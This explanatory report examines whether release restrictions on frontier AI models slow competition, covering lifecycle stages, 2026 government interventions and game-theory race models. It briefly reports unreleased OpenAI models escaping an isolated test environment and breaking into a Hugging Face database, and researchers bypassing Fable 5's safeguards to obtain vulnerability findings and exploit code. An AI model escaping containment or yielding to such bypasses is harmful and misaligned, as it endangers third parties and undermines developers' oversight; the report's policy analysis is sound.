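# Whether release restrictions on frontier AI models slow the race to build them and reach private training

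## From training to public release: the stages and what can be restricted

A release restriction, or release gate, is any rule, request or company decision that delays, limits or forbids access to a trained AI model by anyone outside the company that developed it. Governments and companies apply such restrictions mostly to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. It is unclear whether these restrictions slow the competition between developers or let rivals catch up in publicly available models while the leader moves ahead in private. It is also unclear whether a rule about releases or downloads can affect training that continues inside a company.

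In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the company agreed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release by 8 July, ending a preview for about 20 vetted partners.

How such a delay affects competition depends on what the developer and its rivals can do with their models in the meantime. A model goes through several stages before public release, and some never reach the last stages.

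### The stages of a model's life

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly the parts of an artificial neural network act on one another. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over enormous collections of text, images and other data and adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors. The result is a base model, which holds most of the general knowledge that later versions draw on but makes a poor assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At this point, only the developer's researchers can use the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. Companies have commercial reasons to keep the model secret, because disclosure could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release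 (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

Post-training turns the base model into a usable one. Much of it is reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Other post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. A developer can therefore make a model considerably more capable out of public view after the expensive first run has ended. It can also pause this work separately from any decision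 about release. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access in September 2026, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October.

Internal testing looks for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. The developer's own staff do most of it, sometimes before their colleagues can use the model. Anthropic, for example, assessed its Claude Mythos Preview model before internal use, according to the April 2026 system card, the document that records the model's tests. A few outsiders may also know of a model and have access to it, as in a pre-release review, where a government or another outside body tests the finished model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the nonprofit evaluator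 METR in January 2025, objected that a test just before release does nothing about theft of the weights, or about misuse and misbehaviour during training and internal use. The objection gained some weight in July 2026, when versions of GPT-5.6 without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped OpenAI's isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

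The next stage is internal deployment, and researchers disagree about what the term covers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it similarly. Charnock and colleagues object that this excludes models that are sold to customers but also used by the developer's own staff for research, engineering or generating training data. The wider definition suits questions about competition better, because developers keep using their models after putting them on sale. This report therefore uses "internal deployment" to mean a developer's use of its own model for real work, including research on the next model, whether or not the model has been on sale, and "unreleased model" to mean one that has never left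 the company.

During internal deployment, the model is used by employees, sometimes only one closed-off team, who often have a version that customers never get. Companies keep "helpful-only" models, which haven't been trained to refuse requests and so comply with any of them. An internal system may also have permission to read the company's code or start training runs. Outsiders learn of this when the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper note that internal use produces none of the user reports, press coverage or scrutiny by competitors that follow a launch.

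This stage can last a long time. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before the public could use it. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *From Claude Mythos‘ system card*. Four months later the public still could not use it, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from the nonprofit AI Futures Project that criticizes the delay. The 2026 update of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that companies appear to have used internally before release.

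Some companies now require checks before they deploy a model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. For its model Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory evaluation of alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) before broader use by staff. These checks are company decisions, but they show that internal deployment can be restricted separately from release.

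Limited outside access comes next. The developer, or a government, draws up an approved-customer list of the organisations that may use a particular restricted model. The developer has usually announced the model by this time, but very few people outside the company can check what it does. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and makes a fresh decision before each one. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 as a family of models over time so that people could study the effects of each stage, according to OpenAI's (2024) comment to a US government agency.

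General access is usually through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Anyone who accepts the terms and pays can use the model, and its existence is public knowledge. The developer keeps control of the weights, so it can still tighten a filter, bar an account or withdraw the model. OpenAI gave the ability to adjust access later as one reason for offering GPT-3 through an API in 2020. Competitors can also sign up and use the model in their own research, or attempt distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities.

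Some developers go further and publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it privately and train it further, and the developer cannot reliably tell who has done so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. A restriction imposed after publication can discourage new downloads but does not remove existing copies.

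### Why release does not finish a model

After releasing an AI model, the developer keeps the original and can go on changing it. Starting from one base model, the developer can run another round of reinforcement learning, add new data or train for a different kind of task, then sell the result months later under a new version number. Version numbers matter less inside the company. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems have no customers who need stability, so a developer can adjust them continuously, with no clear point at which a new model begins.

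A model can also help build its successor by writing the software that runs experiments, producing training data or looking for faults in a training run. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. They also cite Anthropic's statement that its staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of that model's own development, which means that internal deployment and training overlapped. By June 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer. OpenAI disclosed soon afterwards that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

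These figures all come from the companies themselves, and none measures how much sooner the next model arrives. AI research needs code, but it also needs computing power for experiments and people to decide which experiments are worth running. The figures do show that developers use their models heavily to build new ones, and that they can do this without releasing the models publicly.

Continued training covers both further training of a withheld or released model and training of its successor, whether by the developer or by anyone else who has the weights. A restriction that only postpones a launch leaves the developer with everything it needs for both. METR makes the related security point that a company can end the risks of public access by closing the interface, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but the trained weights still exist and could still be stolen.

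### Public gap, private lead and internal-public gap

A developer's best internal model may differ from its best public one, so calling one developer "ahead" of another can mean two things. The public gap is the difference in capability between the leader's best public model and a rival's. The private lead is the difference between their best internal models. The internal-public gap is the difference between a single developer's best internal model and its best public one.

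Suppose that capability fitted on one scale of points, and that two developers stood as follows.

| | Best internal model | Best public model | Internal-public gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Developer B | 85 | 75 | 10 |

The public gap is 80 − 75 = 5 points in A's favour. A's private lead is 100 − 85 = 15. The quantities fit together in a simple way:

private lead = public gap + A's internal-public gap − B's internal-public gap

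or 15 = 5 + 20 − 10. Now let a restriction postpone A's next launch while B releases its internal model of 85 points. In public B has overtaken A by 5 points. A's private lead is still 15, because nothing has changed inside either company. How the private lead develops over the following months depends on what each developer does with its internal model and its money, which the arithmetic cannot settle.

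A company's internal model may be far ahead of its public one at finding software flaws but barely ahead at anything else, so Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose the difference by field. Outsiders can measure the gap between public models but have to guess about internal ones, and their guesses can be wrong. Stix and colleagues cite a journalist's inquiry in which an Anthropic employee, the only source for the claim, said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

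The gap between the models a developer uses internally and those it offers the public can have several causes, and a rule that addresses one may not affect the others. One cause is delay, as when OpenAI had GPT-4 for months before releasing it. The length of a delay is only a rough guide to the size of the gap, because the same delay opens a wider gap when progress is faster. Another cause is safeguards. Customers of Fable 5 and partners with access to Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable 5's safeguards block some kinds of work. A developer may also keep its largest model internal and sell smaller ones. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to hold back the base model, because it costs too much to serve and rivals might distil it, and to sell cheaper models distilled from it. The interviews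 provide only forecasts from a small group: of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment.

### What "slowing the race" can mean

In AI policy, a race is competition in which each developer gains from being first or ahead, and so has reason to move faster or take less care than it would without competitors. People who want to slow the race have different goals.

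Some people who talk about slowing the race mean slower public launches. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its stricter safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and by then it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Slower launches give users, competitors and governments more time before they have to deal with each new model, and launch dates are easy to check.

Others mean slower growth of the best capability anywhere, including inside companies. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, partly by slowing research itself. A later launch date would not achieve this aim if the leading internal model kept improving at the same rate. Checking that rate would require information from inside the companies.

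Another aim is to reduce the pressure to cut safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can push developers to put speed before risk management. If every developer had to complete the same tests, none would lose ground to a competitor by doing them properly. This could be true even if capabilities grew just as fast. Any effect would show in how long companies test, what they skip and whether they act on bad results.

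A restriction may achieve one of these aims but not the others. A compulsory one-month wait before every launch delays public access, but engineers can spend the month training the next model. A limit on the computing power for new training runs would slow the growth of capability without delaying the release of existing models. The aims can also conflict. A delay that gives one company's testers more time may persuade another company that it has a chance to catch up. Restrictions may also have indirect effects, since a developer that cannot sell a model loses income it could have spent on the next one, and its rivals lose the chance to use or copy that model.

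## The release restrictions tried so far

Until June 2026, AI companies in the United States decided for themselves when to release a model and to whom, though some let government staff test models first. Anthropic had done so for nearly two years, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That June, President Trump ordered officials to set up a review of the most capable new models, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from sale, and officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

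### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user gives it. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), the company said it feared malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It also withheld the training data and code.

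The versions differed in their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Between releases, its staff looked for signs of misuse, and a few outside research groups studied the larger versions under agreements with the company. In November OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

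Outsiders built their own versions of the largest GPT-2 model before OpenAI released it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained a copy, but he decided against publishing it after talking to OpenAI and others. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, published a model of the same size on 22 August and estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI released the original more than ten weeks later.

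OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps because it had published the weights. The models restricted in 2026 were not open-weight, so their developers could still withdraw them after launch.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it is good at finding flaws in software. The model can also work out how to exploit them, which shortens the time a hacker needs to prepare an attack, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). From April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers found them. By early June Anthropic was crediting the model with discovering thousands of vulnerabilities.

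Anthropic drew up this approved-customer list itself, but Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that government officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company.

Anthropic had not released the Preview to the public by the middle of the year, but on 9 June it released a newer model, as Fable 5 for general use and as Mythos 5 for a few Glasswing partners doing defensive work. Ordinary customers got a Mythos-type model, with its most dangerous cyber abilities blocked, about two months after the first partners did.

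### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of its provisions concern defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against cyberattack. Section 3 covers new AI models and gave several agencies 60 days to build a testing process and a framework for cooperating with developers.

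The testing process uses classified benchmarks to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

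The 30 days therefore come before release to the partners, and public release comes later. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, also describes a narrower release to trusted partners in place of an immediate public one. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last and includes no procedure for when officials dislike what they find. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reported that an earlier draft would have asked for access up to 90 days before release.

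The last clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. This limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that departments hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's powers over exports, which it used ten days later. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not, for example, sue under the order over a review that had lasted 31 days.

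### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

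Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so the ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

The Commerce Department can send such a letter to a single company without first making a general rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and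 Russia.

The firm's lawyers considered the order new in both its target and its reach. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. One Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

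Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

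Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reported that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that recalling models over bypasses this narrow would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. The administration believes Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The comparison with other models is good evidence that this bypass added little to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it provides no evidence about bypasses that nobody had found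 yet.

The government relaxed the order in steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex to a second letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline.

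Anthropic brought it back with a stricter filter, a new classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content). Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for testing and research. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

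### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the same day as the exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the roughly 20 partners mentioned above, having first shown the model's capabilities to the government. OpenAI had agreed to a request, whereas Anthropic had received a legal order with penalties.

Accounts differ on who chose the customers. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as describing them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials knew their names. Semafor described the partners as government-approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, evidently thought officials were choosing them. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that he wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI called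 the arrangement a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. After the Commerce Department cleared a wide release, OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

By the end of June, Anthropic and OpenAI both had lists of approved customers, which differed mainly in who controlled them. Anthropic had picked the original Glasswing partners. Lutnick decided which organisations could have Mythos 5 without a licence and could remove any of them. OpenAI and the government both had some part in the GPT-5.6 list, and Executive Order 14409 provides for joint selection in future. The order gives only a general purpose for the selection, without criteria that an organisation could meet to qualify. Customers abroad had particular reason to worry about this, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by their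 new dependence on decisions in Washington.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The 60 days the order allowed for the voluntary framework ended on 1 August. Soon afterwards, an official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which cites unnamed people briefed on White House meetings with the industry.

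The framework reportedly applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It covers those that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either criterion. Open models are exempt, and the text expressly rules out any reading that would restrict them after release.

A developer that takes part would keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, limit its employees' access and log in detail who uses the model. How far this affects internal deployment depends on wording that the White House has not released. Officials from several offices would conduct the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably not be involved.

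The framework as reported doesn't quite match the order. Under the order, the NSA director designates a model as covered based on its cyber capabilities, and section 3 makes no exception for open models. "National security risks" is broader and could include help with biological weapons. The final text may be more precise than the summaries that reached Axios, but developers outside the meetings can't check.

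Classifying the tests makes sense, since an attacker could learn from them which abilities worry the NSA most. That reason hardly applies to procedures, such as which companies may join or how officials choose trusted partners, and the order does not require those to be secret. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favours the big companies, which had read the rules, over open-source developers, most of whom had no part in the preview.

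The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News, or on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. It is unclear whether it has released or revised the text since then. The administration's 3 December announcement concerned a separate agreement, the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed in September. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the dates announced that day concerns a waiting period before release. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy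 Roundup*.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review before releasing it in September 2026. In August the company had warned that it could not rule out that the model's cyber abilities had reached the level it calls "Critical". On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) treated Astra as the company's first model at that level.

The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI announced that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get access over the following days. The version for general use refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen that group through a programme called Daybreak, but has announced no date for giving most customers those capabilities.

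### Whether this amounts to licensing

Licensing ordinarily means that a developer needs official permission before it acts and faces a penalty for acting without it. The letter of 12 June fits this definition. It applied to foreign nationals' access to two named models and was in force for 18 days. It is less clear whether the government's reviews of other models also amount to licensing.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary, cites the clause against mandatory licensing, and contrasts the approach with the Biden administration's "top-down" regulation. It also says the White House does not pick winners and losers. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the handling of the Anthropic case, saying the government had addressed its concerns in just two weeks. The record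 supports the White House on some points. Section 3 of the order does not compel any developer to submit a model, and both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reached the public within three weeks of the government's intervention.

OpenAI accepts testing but objects to the government choosing customers, and it has called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable, according to Axios. Anthropic would give the government more formal power than the June order does. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It complained that the order met none of these conditions.

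Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had already listed as an open question whether the framework was truly voluntary. The events of June give reason to doubt that it was. OpenAI received its request shortly after the government had taken its main competitor's best model off the market, so it may not have felt free to refuse. Lutnick also wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is the wording an official would use for a permit.

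"Voluntary review with a threat behind it" describes the system better than either side's label. The Commerce Department has shown that it can end public access to a model within hours, and Executive Order 14409 does not change that power. The strength of the threat depends partly on the courts, since a judge who shared Mayer Brown's doubts about remote access could remove much of it. It also depends on what officials would do if a developer declined a review and released its model anyway, which no developer did in these cases.

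### The cases compared

| Case | Who decided | What was withheld, and from whom | How long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | The three larger versions, from the public | 14 February to 5 November 2019 | OpenAI published the full model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | The model, from everyone outside Project Glasswing | From April 2026 | No general release by mid-2026; Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June |
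| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Access for foreign nationals; Anthropic cut off all users | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Worldwide return with a stricter filter |
| Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Access for foreign nationals; Anthropic cut off all users | 12 to 26 June 2026 for approved US organisations; controls on others until 30 June | Return to approved organisations, then an end to the controls |
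| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | The model, from everyone except about 20 partners | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | General release after Commerce Department clearance |
| Covered models under Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | New closed models, from trusted partners and the public | Up to 30 days before partner access; no stated limit on the partner stage | Framework final in August 2026, still unpublished on 13 October |
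| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, after submission for government review | The model, from most customers at first; full cyber abilities, from all but a few testers | Days for general access from 3 September 2026; no announced end for the cyber limit | General release with advanced cyber requests blocked |

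## How formal models represent a race between developers

Outsiders can rarely observe how an AI company trades safety work against speed, and nobody can rerun 2026 without its release restrictions. Researchers have therefore turned to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A race model specifies the competitors, the choices open to each and the payoffs from every combination of choices. The modeller then looks for a stable combination, usually a Nash equilibrium, in which no competitor could gain by changing only its own choice.

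A model like this can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions and fails when one of them changes. It is a poor tool for forecasting, because nobody knows how to measure the hostility between two companies or the chance of a disaster. The models described in detail below also leave out much of what happened in 2026, including government review of AI models, competitors copying each other's systems, and income from customers paying for further research.

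### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a careless team can beat a more capable one.

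The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping seldom changes who wins.

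How much a team skimps on safety depends on what it knows. Suppose there are two teams and neither knows even its own capability. In equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains εes/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(2e). If that figure exceeds 1, both teams choose complete safety.

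In the next case, each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's. The more capable team wins in equilibrium, so a team's chance of winning is x/μ. A stronger team is already more likely to win and has more to lose from a disaster, so it takes more care. Weighing gains against losses as before gives a safety level of s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a team's safety is half its capability.

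If both teams know both capabilities, only the size of the lead, Δ, matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the other team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. The leader therefore keeps its safety down to Δ/e so that its rival has no reason to try. When e = 1 and Δ = 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

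The overall chance of disaster is the average over all the capabilities that the two teams might have. The formulas give the following results for two sets of values.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, knowing a rival's capability makes a disaster more likely. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, and the probability of that falls as 1/μ² as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. The probability of a close race falls more slowly, as 1/μ.

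The second row shows the opposite. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low, although their abstract presents the danger of information as general.

A public launch shows rivals much of what a developer can do, so a restriction that kept an AI model's abilities secret would move the race from the last column of the table towards the middle one. The chance of disaster would fall from 42% to 33% in the first case and rise from 42% to 56% in the second, so even in this formal model secrecy helps only under some conditions. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they would need for any agreement to slow down.

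The restrictions of 2026 also gave competitors more information than one might expect. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview while withholding the model, and OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber abilities before releasing it. Competitors learn less from such disclosures than from using the models, but they still learn that someone is ahead. In the formal model, this kind of information can make a close rival dangerous.

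The number of competitors also affects the danger. Extra teams raise it when capabilities are public or wholly unknown. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, extra teams lower it, because a weak team is then less likely to win. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed and increases the risk of catastrophe. On this reasoning, a review process that only large companies could afford might lower the danger by reducing the number of racers, even if it had other faults.

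### When the stronger competitor can lose

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, although real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model for two competing states but change that rule. Each state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety. The first state's chance of winning is now

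exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the older model. A lead of 0.2 in performance gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20.

When m is low, cutting safety raises a state's chance of winning so little that neither state takes the risk. The danger generally grows with m. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, private knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than public knowledge when m is below about 6, and public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above that.

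The reversal happens because luck affects the two kinds of risk-taker differently. Under public knowledge, the danger comes from close rivals, because a small cut in safety can decide the race between them. As luck plays a larger part (as m falls), such a cut matters much less, and both rivals soon become more careful. Under secrecy, the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they expect to be behind, and their reasons for gambling change slowly as m falls.

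Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and high when a technology improves on an existing one or when a race nears its end. Frontier AI partly fits both the low and high cases, because each new model extends known methods but developers cannot be sure which research ideas will work. In a plain-language summary, *Information in risky technology races*, they point out that leading AI companies published their capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to what the older model predicts. They favour disclosure at early, uncertain stages of development, but warn against relying heavily on any one model, including theirs.

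Historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues show how secrecy might backfire. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried its own programme. When it discovered the error in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. A developer that can only guess at a competitor's internal model could overestimate it in the same way. But other cases support secrecy. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United States rushed to launch its own four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no comparable race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are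 weak evidence of how often rivals behave this way.

In another version of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing unfinished technology. Both states then take less care, because each receives a smaller share of the benefit of its own precautions. This version is closer to AI development, where an AI model can do harm before anyone wins or releases anything, as OpenAI's escaped models did at Hugging Face.

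### Safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how habits spread when people copy whoever is doing well. In the model, developers race in pairs, compare results, and tend to adopt the conduct of more successful competitors rather than calculate an equilibrium.

A race takes W steps. At each step the developers share an income b from products sold along the way, and the first to finish gets a much larger prize B. A safe developer pays a cost c at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips the cost and moves at a higher speed s (not the safety level s above), but it loses everything with probability p. If others discover its conduct during a step, it loses that step's income. Some developers start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous choice.

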